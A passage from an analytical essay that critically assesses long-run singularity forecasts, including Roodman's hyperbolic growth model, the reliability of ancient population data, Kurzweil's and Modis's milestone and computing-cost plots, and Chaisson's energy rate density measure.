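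Roodman tested for such failures himself. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the next observation fell among the model's predictions. If the model were correct, these positions would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The last four observations, from 1990 on, were all low. Roodman concludes that growth in the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history suggested, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier. He also says that nineteenth-century growth seems to have broken with the past.

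Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the time the world economy took to double and finds an almost straight line heading for zero early in this century. A comment archived with the post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that output has doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth has fallen from about 6% to about 3.5%. With B = 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19%. The comment adds that such a fall seems unprecedented and that growth may have peaked. Nobody can check whether the fall is unprecedented against data from antiquity, when three doublings took thousands of years and the growth rates are guesses.

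Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson offers an explanation for why growth has not accelerated since 1880 in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the models he finds most plausible, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so a steadily growing population of inventors produces only steady growth in output. The same models produce acceleration when extra output leads to more people, as it did for most of history but no longer does. Growth would accelerate again only if extra output could once more produce extra inventors, and Roodman thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible way for that to happen. The argument is sensible, but if it is right, the model cannot date the singularity, because data on past output do not show when machines will be able to do research.

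The strength of the feedback is also in doubt. Roodman converts B into a measure of research returns, which is zero if a given outlay always adds the same amount to productivity and negative if it adds less as technology advances. His long series implies a value of 0.20, give or take 0.18. When he adapted Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' study of the United States from 1930 to 2015, he got −3.0. Converting −3.0 back gives a B of only about 0.15, which at today's growth rate would put the pole about 180 years away. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the forecast depends heavily on assuming that one B holds for all of history.

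### Where the ancient figures come from

The series begins in 10,000 BCE with world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated as 4 million people times $400 per person.

The population estimates for this period come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Kremer had also used. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their method, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, examined how well anyone can know premodern growth rates. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE back to their source and found that, as far as he could tell, they all derive from a single speculative paragraph.

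In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey estimated the population of 300,000 BCE at one million by multiplying an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an assumed inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Kenneth Weiss did a similar calculation in 1984 and published a figure of half a million for the period between 500,000 and a million years ago. Roodman noticed that Weiss's density and area multiply to 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Deevey's figure for a million years ago is 125,000, so the estimates for roughly the same period range from 125,000 to 9.65 million, a factor of 77.

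Estimates for later dates agree much better and rarely differ by more than 30%. But researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The HYDE database, which climate modellers use, lists an uncertainty of 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE, but gives no probability that the true values fall within those ranges.

The $400 is more a definition than a measurement. The economic historian Angus Maddison used it as the cost of bare subsistence, and Roodman assumed that income per head stood at that level in 10,000 BCE and earlier. He used Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and between these dates he let income rise and fall with population. This method gets the Black Death's effect on income backwards. World income per head in Roodman's series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but incomes in Europe are thought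 to have risen after the plague because the survivors had more land each.

De Long, whose figures Roodman used as a check, took another route. He measured how income per head and population growth had moved together between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, found that each extra percentage point of growth went with $1,165 more income, and applied the rule to the previous million years. Roodman doubts that a relationship from an age of escape from Malthus holds for the age before it. The two methods give these results:

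| Year | Maddison | De Long's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

They disagree about whether the average person became richer or poorer in the first millennium, but these changes in income are small compared with the growth in population, which rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. The output series before modern times is therefore essentially population multiplied by a near-constant, and it adds little independent evidence to the population series that von Foerster and Kremer had already fitted. In an early draft, Roodman conceded that calling such output "observed" stretches the truth. His model also fails when he applies it to income per head alone, with the median simulated history reaching infinite income by 6600 BCE.

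### One long acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel accepted that growth is far faster now than in antiquity, but asked whether it had been speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, as hyperbolic growth requires, or had jumped once, over a few centuries. When he fitted the growth rate to a power of population using only data up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, the exponent for exponential growth, and is well below Kremer's value of about 1. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are poor.

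Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1, because any positive B leads to a pole. He is right about the mathematics. It also means that Garfinkel's range counts less against Roodman than against Kremer, because Roodman's 0.55 is just above its upper end. But the range includes zero, so it does not support acceleration before 1700 either. Roodman's check with higher and lower ancient figures does not show that acceleration, because he ran it on a series that includes the modern surge, which alone makes B positive.

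Much of the dispute depends on the estimate for year 0, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed in his reply to Garfinkel. Suppose that the world grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, turning 4 million people into 52 billion by year 0. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for year 0 is too low, and growth up to 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, or about 400 million people in year 0. That is high, but not absurd, and the evidence of acceleration largely disappears. Christiano accepted that an error of this size was quite possible.

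He still preferred continuous acceleration, partly because it is simpler. A model with separate exponentials for foragers, farmers and industry has more adjustable constants than a single hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is false. He added that three exponentials fit the figures after 1500 badly, and those figures are the best available. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. The period is also unusual, because maize and potatoes had just arrived from the Americas, and its data are poor. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

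Garfinkel also thought that the three ways of life differed enough to have different maximum growth rates. Foragers on the move cannot accumulate much capital. Farmers can clear land, breed animals and improve crops, but they depend on muscle and plants for energy. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano found the break between foraging and farming convincing, because the food people grow can overtake the food they find. He was less convinced by the break between farming and industry. If seven separate things changed between the two, there must be a reason they changed together, since changes at scattered dates would produce a smooth curve. Garfinkel pointed to the historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then paid for more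 invention. He admitted that such accounts are never wholly satisfying.

Archaeological evidence might eventually settle the matter. Garfinkel looked at studies that estimate past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. They suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions, roughly when intensive farming began. Christiano distrusted the method for societies that were changing what they made and left behind, and Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the data were useless for this purpose. But Roodman called these studies his favourite part of Garfinkel's work and said that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

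Like the hyperbola, Robin Hanson's version of the episodes fits recent decades poorly. He treated world output as a sum of exponentials that were all present two million years ago, with the faster ones starting so small that they took far longer to become noticeable. His industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, whereas output took 19 years to double after 2000. Growth in steps is also compatible with a singularity. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next step brought a similar speedup, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Roodman notes that a further step could follow almost at once, which leads back to a pole. But two ratios are very little to extrapolate from, and they don't show when the next step will come.

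Later studies disagree on how many stages of growth there were. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots the reciprocal of world output and finds a single straight line, which implies a single hyperbola, followed by a turn to slower growth. But plotting reciprocals gives most prominence to the smallest values, which are the oldest and least certain. Yakovenko, as we saw, finds a break in population growth around 1700. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds three periods of accelerating growth, the last from 1680 to 1966, and three of constant growth. All these studies rely on reconstructions of the kind Garfinkel criticised, and dividing a series into six periods makes it much easier to get a good fit.

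The blog Cold Takes, which uses the accelerating pattern in its own arguments about the future, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. "Ambiguous" seems more accurate than "reasonable". The figures before 1500 cannot distinguish slow acceleration from constant growth with interruptions. Roodman's percentile test, the only formal check on the smooth acceleration model, counted against it in both the nineteenth century and recent decades. A gradual jump in growth between about 1500 and 1900 explains the reliable part of the record at least as well, but this explanation is weakened because its supporters chose the number and timing of the jumps after seeing the data.

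Comparing regions with separate histories would be a fairer test. The Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia before 1500, so if size drives growth, their smaller population should have accelerated later and more slowly. Roodman considered this comparison but abandoned it because McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates for the Americas between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

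## Ray Kurzweil's plots of historical milestones and of computing power per dollar

Estimates of population and output before 1500 are poor, but geologists and archaeologists have dated many far older turning points. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used such dates to argue that evolution and technology have been speeding up for billions of years. His chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The events run from the origin of life to the computer, or in another version from the first stars to the Internet. They fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking toward the present.

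### How Theodore Modis built the list

The Moscow social scientist Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could not trace the data behind the first version. The second version uses a list by Theodore Modis, a business forecaster trained in physics. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he began with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. After critics objected that the choice might be biased, he assembled thirteen lists containing 302 dates. They include timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and Encyclopaedia Britannica, a list that the biochemist Paul Boyer wrote for him, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Modis assigned the exact dates in several of the lists. The thirteenth list is his own, and he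 acknowledges that the other twelve influenced it.

The lists often disagree. They date the Big Bang from 13 to 20 billion years ago, and modern humans appear 15,000 years ago in the museum's list but 100,000 years ago in Britannica's. To combine the lists, Modis sorted all the dates into time buckets that get logarithmically longer with age. He chose the sizes so that each bucket caught one cluster of dates, and he used the peaks of the clusters as his 28 "canonical" milestones. This method favours milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which is the pattern the chart displays, although the clusters may be real.

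Modis wanted to measure complexity, for which no agreed unit exists. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The complexity added by milestone *i* is therefore

ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ

where I is the common importance and ΔTᵢ is the gap in years. Under this definition, "complexity" is just the reciprocal of the gap. A milestone followed by another after 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100 years, regardless of what either of them was. No separate measurement of complexity enters the calculation.

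### A peak or a pole

Kurzweil saw continuing acceleration in data of this kind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated that the rate of "paradigm shifts" was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The list he later plotted in his book shows little sign of this, since the last two gaps between milestones are 50 and 45 years.

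Modis fitted two curves to the same gaps, plotting against each milestone's number instead of its date. In the first, complexity rises exponentially, by a factor of 2.13 at each milestone, so each gap is 47% as long as the one before. As with Hawkins's mindsteps, such gaps add up to a finite total, here about 25 years. Modis's exponential is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time, and it goes to infinity in the 2020s. The second curve is the slope of an S-curve, so it rises to a peak and then falls.

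The S-curve fitted better than the exponential, with a chi-squared (a measure of misfit) of 20.2 for 24 degrees of freedom, compared with 28.3 for 25. Modis converted these into confidence levels of 70% and 30%, so neither curve fits badly. He preferred the S-curve partly because the exponential would place all future change within one lifetime. On the S-curve, change peaks at milestone 27.89, or about 1990, and then slows down. Because an S-curve is symmetrical, he also concluded that the universe would last roughly another 15 billion years, an estimate based on only 27 gaps between milestones.

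The position of the peak depends on the last few gaps, for which there is the least evidence. Among the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its format distorted the dates. He therefore took the recent milestones from his own list, placing them at about 1900, 1950 and 1995. Each had only one date, so he could not calculate an error from the spread and used the average error of the other milestones. If he had added the microprocessor of 1971, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995 would have split into gaps of 21 and 24 years, and his complexity measure would have more than doubled after 1950 instead of staying almost level.

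The two curves give different dates for the milestones that follow the Internet in 1995. The exponential predicts milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve predicts the next one in 2033. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, written with twenty more years of data, Modis reported that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared. This is evidence against the exponential, although Modis decided what counted as a milestone.

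Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next in 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and dates AI to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted. The last three gaps on this list are 46, 46 and 28 years, so by his own measure change has sped up again. He fits the S-curve's slope to the first thirteen complexity values and reports an R² of 0.980, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But eight of those values are close to zero, so the R² mainly reflects how closely a curve with three constants fits the other five. The peak, where change stops accelerating, is now at milestone 13.71, or about 2015. His estimate of that date has moved by about 25 years in 24 years.

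Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, made a separate list of twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the sequence converged on 2004. Korotayev later took the reciprocal of each gap as the rate of change, y, and fitted a power law to both lists:

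y = C/(T − t)^β

| List | C | β | Pole (T) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's, as plotted by Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

With β so close to 1, these are simple hyperbolas. They give about one major shift per century at 200 years before the pole, and one per millennium at 2,000 years before it. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, although an exponential fits it badly and a curve of the form 1/x, which appears a few pages later in Kurzweil's book, fits it very well.

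Korotayev does not expect infinitely fast change in 2029. World population followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity at almost the same date, but it departed from that curve decades before then, and he thinks technology has already begun to slow down in the same way. Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev thus made three different forecasts from nearly the same milestone dates.

### Why the line is straight

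Someone could list one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago, and so on, without considering whether history has accelerated.

| Years ago | Years until the next event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 90,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| … | … |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 9 |

The gap is always nine-tenths of the age, so on log-log axes the points lie exactly on a straight line of slope 1. The rate of change is 1.11 divided by the age, which is a hyperbola with its pole at the present. The same is true if each date is f times closer to the present than the one before. The gap is then (1 − 1/f) times the age, and the constant C in Korotayev's equation is 1/(1 − 1/f), which is 2 when f is 2. His values of 2.054 and 1.886 therefore mean that both lists contain roughly one event for every halving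 of the distance to the present. A more detailed list would give a larger C.

A straight line shows that the listed milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but not why. Important inventions could have arrived steadily, one every ten years for the last million years, while historians remembered only one from each tenfold span of time before the present (10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on). Their list would then produce the line in the table even though the pace of invention had not accelerated.

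Real lists are less regular, but most of the irregularity is hard to see on the chart's axes. The gaps in Modis's list run from 45 years to 6 billion, so doubling a gap moves its point by only about 4% of the chart's height. It also hardly matters which event each point represents. The 2002 list dates the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago, while the 2026 list puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

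David LePoire, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses dates that are each roughly a third of the one before. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* puts transitions at 5 billion, 1.5 billion, 500 million and 150 million years ago, and continues in the same steps down to 50 years ago. In *Exploring Time Patterns in Big History*, LePoire explains that he rounds the dates because he is working with geometric factors. He found a plausible event for every date, including mammals at 150 million years ago, agriculture at 15,000 years ago and a commercial revolution at 1,500 years ago, but this is not difficult with so many events to choose from.

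Korotayev's very high R² values are also weak evidence for the date of the pole. Repeating his fit on Modis's dates gives an R² of 0.9989 for a pole in 2029, about 0.9986 for one in 2000, and still more than 0.998 for one in 2100. Moving the pole by several decades affects only the last few points, because the others are thousands to billions of years from it. Panov's list gives a pole in 2004 by his own method and in 2027 by Korotayev's. *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire and colleagues, describes a study in which Korotayev and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to technological transitions over the last 40,000 years. The R² was again 0.99, but the pole fell in the early twenty-second century.

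The blogger Kevin Drum noticed a related problem when the book appeared. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present, so in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) Drum extended the line to the previous month. On the extended line, world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, whose time axis cannot reach into the future, and that he had meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. Kurzweil is right that the chart cannot support a forecast. But the same line would appear if older events were missing from the record, so the chart is also weak evidence about the past.

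### What people remember, and whether separate lists help

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of milestones and then suggested how it might mislead. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he placed one turning point 64 lifetimes before 2040 (writing and the first civilisations) and others at successive halvings of that distance, ending with the close of the Cold War half a lifetime before 2040. All the dates fit to within about ten per cent. He then proposed that both individuals and societies may divide the past into intervals that get exponentially longer the further back they go, and devote the same amount of memory to each, which would produce the list in the table above. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* raises the same problem for Kurzweil, because the historians he relies on are all our contemporaries and presumably share a bias.

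Modis has some sympathy with this. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he repeats his earlier comment that fading memory alone would explain why milestones crowd towards the present. The same crowding would appear in any period, including the 1950s, when von Neumann thought he could see a singularity approaching. He answers that a handful of the most important events should still be remembered after 700,000 years, and that people recognised the importance of most of them at once. People may have recognised the Internet's importance at once, but nobody recorded what people thought of the first burials. The crowding could also arise because a list-maker remembers older events well but groups them together, counting all of agriculture as one milestone while giving nuclear energy and the Internet one each.

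The stronger reply is that separate lists agree. Korotayev was at first sceptical of both Modis and Panov, objecting to their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind when he found that their lists gave nearly the same equation, though neither man had known of the other's work. They had no sources in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. The two lists match only loosely between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. In a later chapter, Korotayev considers the Weber–Fechner law, that people perceive differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. He accepts that it could produce a hyperbolic list, but holds that real acceleration explains most of the pattern.

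The agreement is good evidence that neither man adjusted his list to fit a curve, but much weaker evidence of acceleration, because the suspected bias does not depend on which books a person reads. Both men worked around 2000, and both wanted a couple of dozen events covering four billion years or more. If each spread his events roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, their equations had to agree, even if the two lists had no events in common. An event-by-event match would be more surprising, but the lists do not match that way for most of prehistory.

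Korotayev also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that human population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to the factor of 2.67 by which the gaps shrank. This match does not show that the milestones are linked to population. If population is proportional to 1/(T − t), it grows by a factor f whenever the time remaining until T shrinks by a factor f, so any dates spaced like Panov's would give Fomin's result, whatever happened on them.

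Schmidhuber's remark about contemporary historians suggests a better test, which is to fit the same equation to lists of great turning points written in 1750, 1850 and 1950. If the acceleration is real, the early lists should give a pole in the twenty-first century, although imprecisely. If the pattern comes from memory, the pole for each list should fall near its author's lifetime. The slope of the milestone plot cannot measure how much human technology has accelerated, although some acceleration is surely real, since there were no cities or writing 20,000 years ago and people have invented a great deal since.

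### Calculations per second per dollar

Kurzweil's other well-known plot avoids most of these problems because it uses a quantity that people can measure. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for each of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The points curve upwards on a semi-log plot because the doubling time shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001. Growth continued as the technology changed from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits.

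The choice of data still matters to some extent. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, complains that Kurzweil seems to have picked technologies that support his law and left out the many that do not. Processor clock speed, which he did include, stopped following the law when it largely levelled off around 2005, the year the book appeared. Engineers then made chips faster mainly by having them do more work in parallel. Calculations per dollar kept growing, so a trend in a broad measure of performance can outlast the trends in its parts.

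The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the plot into a formula. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. It gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000, and Kurzweil derived dated forecasts from it:

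- around 2023, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for reproducing the functions of a human brain
- around 2037, one cent buys the same amount
- around 2049, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, enough for ten billion brains

We can check the first of these. In 2023 Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, had a list price of $1,599 and a rated speed of about 83 trillion single-precision calculations per second. In year-2000 dollars, that is roughly 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000, about a hundredth of the forecast, even without the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil did not specify how precise the calculations must be. With eight-bit arithmetic, which is much less precise but adequate for many AI programs, the card is about eight times faster but still falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 14.

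The hundredfold error means the hardware was about seven years late, since the formula had reached the card's single-precision level in 2016. That is respectable for a forecast made eighteen years ahead, but the forecast failed on acceleration. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card implies a doubling time of about eighteen months, whereas the formula required one year or slightly more in 2000 and eleven months by 2023. Nvidia's next flagship, the RTX 5090 of 2025, had a rated speed of about 105 trillion single-precision calculations per second and a list price of $1,999, so it offered almost no improvement in speed per dollar. The formula required nearly a fivefold improvement between 2023 and 2025.

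The later forecasts now look much harder to meet. Speed per dollar would have to double about every seven months to get from the 2023 card to a brain's worth of computing for one cent in 2037. Kurzweil also predicted that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors, would end by 2019 and that a new technology would then take over. Chipmakers were still shrinking transistors after 2019, though more slowly, and no new technology had restored the earlier pace.

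### What a correct forecast would have shown

Even if $1,000 had bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, this would not have been evidence of a pole, because Kurzweil's theory does not contain one. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* derives the formula's general shape from two assumptions. Computing speed, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed:

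V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To obtain a double exponential, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they too grow exponentially, as c₃·exp(c₄t). Then

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·exp(c₄t)·W

and W is proportional to exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·exp(c₄t)). The second level of growth thus comes from the assumption about spending, not from computers improving themselves. Kurzweil also considers a hyperbolic version, dW/dt = W^a with a above 1, and rejects it because finite matter and energy seem unlikely to hold infinite knowledge.

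The computing power needed to match a brain is uncertain. Kurzweil estimates that simulating every connection between neurons in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶. By his formula, this thousandfold increase delays the date when $1,000 buys enough computing power only from 2023 to about 2031. But a machine that performs as many calculations as a brain also needs suitable software to think like one. A company with a large budget need not wait until the hardware costs $1,000.

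Even if the forecast had been right, it would not have shown the feedback that Good described. Kurzweil fitted his formula to a century in which people designed the computers, then extended the curve. Hardware could have stayed on that curve either because machines had begun to improve themselves or because engineers had kept up their earlier progress.

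## Eric Chaisson's plot of energy flow through societies and machines

Kurzweil rated machines by the calculations they perform, whereas the Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson rates them by the energy that flows through them. He applies the same measure to people, animals, stars and galaxies. He first examined the idea of a singularity critically when he was asked to write a chapter for a collection on the subject. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) asks whether anyone can assess the technological singularity "in ways that go beyond mere words". He answers with a plot of two rising lines, one for human societies and a steeper one for machines, and concludes that one particular kind of singularity is near.

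### Energy per second, per gram

Chaisson wanted to quantify complexity, by which he means the intricacy and variety of a system's connected parts. Many researchers measure it by information content or by the rate at which a system produces entropy, a measure of disorder. Chaisson finds both too abstract, hard to define in a way everyone accepts and even harder to measure. He prefers energy, which has an agreed definition and units. He adds that storing and processing information takes energy, and he suspects, but admits he cannot prove, that information is itself a kind of energy.

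Total energy would be a poor guide, because a star gives off far more of it than an amoeba and is surely simpler. He therefore divides by mass. Energy rate density, written Φm, is the energy passing through a system per second and per unit of mass:

Φm = P/M

where P is power and M is mass. Chaisson's unit is the erg per second per gram (erg/s/g), and 1 watt per kilogram equals 10,000 of these. The Sun emits 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its Φm is 2. A person who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day runs on about 130 watts. For a body of 70 kg that is 1.9 watts per kilogram, or about 2 × 10⁴ erg/s/g, so a gram of person handles roughly 10,000 times as much energy as a gram of Sun.

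For society as a whole, Chaisson takes all the energy people use and divides it by the mass of all the people. Around 2010, seven billion people used 18 terawatts, or about 2,570 watts each. He gives the result as 5 × 10⁵ erg/s/g, which implies an average body of 50 kg. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, assumes that weight for early farmers. The full calculation is

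18 × 10¹² W ÷ (7 × 10⁹ × 50 kg) ≈ 51 W/kg ≈ 5 × 10⁵ erg/s/g

With the 70 kg that he uses for a single adult, the answer would be 3.7 × 10⁵.

Chaisson leaves buildings, roads and vehicles out of a society's mass. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he defends this by saying nobody includes clothes when weighing a person, or soil when weighing an ant colony. But clothes use no energy, whereas the 18 terawatts include all the fuel burned in the cars, furnaces and power stations whose mass he leaves out. Most of this energy never passes through a human body, and Chaisson remarks that people would fry if it did. For societies, Φm is therefore energy use per person in different units.

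### The two series

The plot combines estimates for past societies with figures for engines and vehicles. These are the main ones:

| System | Date | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 years ago | 3 × 10⁴ |
| Farmers | 10,000 years ago | 10⁵ |
| Industrial societies | 200 years ago | 5 × 10⁵ |
| "Technologists" in the richest countries | today | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Early steam engines | before 1878 | 10⁴ |
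| Otto's four-stroke engine | 1878 | 4 × 10⁴ |
| Daimler's petrol engine | 1899 | 2.2 × 10⁵ |
| The Wright brothers' engine | 1903 | 10⁶ |
| Liberty aircraft engine | First World War | 7.5 × 10⁶ |
| First gas turbines for aircraft | Second World War | 10⁷ |
| Boeing 707 | 1959 | 2.3 × 10⁷ |
| F-35 fighter | about 2012 | 8.2 × 10⁷ |

Chaisson also plots the human brain, which uses about 20 watts and weighs 1.35 kg, at 1.5 × 10⁵. He warns that Φm measures complexity and not necessarily intelligence. The laptop he was using at the time has a value of 2.8 × 10⁵, a little above the brain and far below any aircraft.

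Chaisson draws four conclusions from the plot:

- Φm is rising for both people and machines, and faster for machines.
- Each of the two may now be rising more slowly than before.
- Taken together, they are accelerating "hyper-exponentially".
- A technological singularity, "viewed as an evolutionary milestone, is indeed near".

### A milestone that may already have passed

The fourth conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because Chaisson applies the word "singularity" to any major evolutionary milestone. He counts scores of them, including the first stars, the first life, the Cambrian explosion of animal forms and the birth of language. He considers the technological singularity no more and no less significant than the others. He also says that he does not mean a mathematical singularity, so he does not predict a pole or give a date in his chapter.

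Chaisson describes the fear that machines will supersede the human mind, but he does not claim to have found evidence of runaway artificial intelligence. He says his data are "not accurate enough to test this unsettling fate". The data also cannot show whether people will merge with machines or be overwhelmed by them, and he thinks evolution is not a predictive science. He considers coexistence possible because earlier milestones often led to it. Galaxies did not disappear when they produced stars, and plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit.

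It is hard to say, then, which milestone is supposed to be near. By Chaisson's figures, machines overtook the human brain between 1878 and 1899, industrial society by 1903, and today's richest countries by the end of the First World War, decades before the first electronic computer. If the milestone is the point at which machines pass people on this scale, it is about a century old, and if it is still to come, the plot doesn't show the level at which it would arrive. Chaisson thinks its roots may go back to the beginning of agriculture. With limits this loose, someone could declare the milestone near in almost any century, and no measurement of Φm in the next fifty years could show that it had not happened.

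The plot shows Φm accelerating, a claim that can be checked with measurements. Chaisson says this acceleration puts "meat on the bones" of vague talk that something is speeding up.

### Straight lines on two logarithmic axes

Chaisson states that the plot is log-log and that its straight lines "exhibit exponential growth", but a straight line on log-log axes represents a power law. In his figures for societies, growth is faster than exponential, because the doubling time of Φm keeps shrinking. It was about 170,000 years between hunter-gatherers and farmers, about 4,200 years between farmers and industrial societies, and about 100 years since then.

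It matters a great deal where the time axis begins. Chaisson's axis covers the last few million years, with societies spread over millions of years and machines over hundreds. That is practical on a logarithmic scale only if time counts back from roughly the present. If it counted forward from the earliest societies, the whole age of machines would fit into a sliver at the right-hand edge too thin to see. With τ as the number of years before the present, a rising straight line is then the hyperbola

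Φm = C/τ^k

where C and k are positive constants. As on Kurzweil's milestone plot, the pole is the present whatever the data, because the zero of the axis is there.

The law also fails as it approaches that date. The slope k is about 0.35 from hunter-gatherers to farmers and about 0.41 from farmers to industrial societies. With k = 0.4, energy use per person should grow at a rate of 0.4/τ. That gives 0.2% a year two centuries ago, which is reasonable, but 4% a year ten years ago and 40% a year last year. Energy use did not grow like that, so a straight line on this plot can at most describe the distant past.

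Another difficulty is that a logarithmic axis has no zero, and Chaisson's 2011 table dates today's technologists to zero years ago, so anyone plotting them has to choose another position. That choice changes the slope of the last stretch of the line for societies, even though the measured value stays the same. At 50 years ago the slope is 1.0, much steeper than anything before it. At ten years ago it is 0.46, and the line continues much as before. At one year ago it is 0.26, and growth appears to be slowing.

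The third conclusion, about hyper-exponential growth, comes from adding the two lines. The sum "sweeps upward", as Chaisson says, but quantities per gram cannot sensibly be added. If a kilogram of people and a kilogram of aircraft form one system, its Φm is the average of the two values. The sum also counts some fuel twice, because the kerosene that a jet burns is already part of the energy use of the society that flies it. Even if adding were legitimate, the upward sweep would be expected, because the sum of two exponentials with different constant growth rates bends upwards on a semi-log plot as the faster one takes over. The growth rate of the sum never exceeds that of the faster exponential, so there is no pole.

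Chaisson treats these lines as the tip of a much longer curve, which starts with the first galaxies and which he also calls exponential. He considers it "unequivocal" that Φm has accelerated over billions of years. His 2011 values give a less regular picture:

| From | To | Time for Φm to double |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way (0.5, 12 billion years ago) | Sun (2, 5 billion) | 3.5 billion years |
| Sun | Earth's rocks, seas and air (75, 4 billion) | 190 million years |
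| Earth | Plants (900, 3 billion) | 280 million years |
| Plants | Animals (40,000, 500 million) | 460 million years |
| Animals | Human society (500,000, today) | 140 million years |

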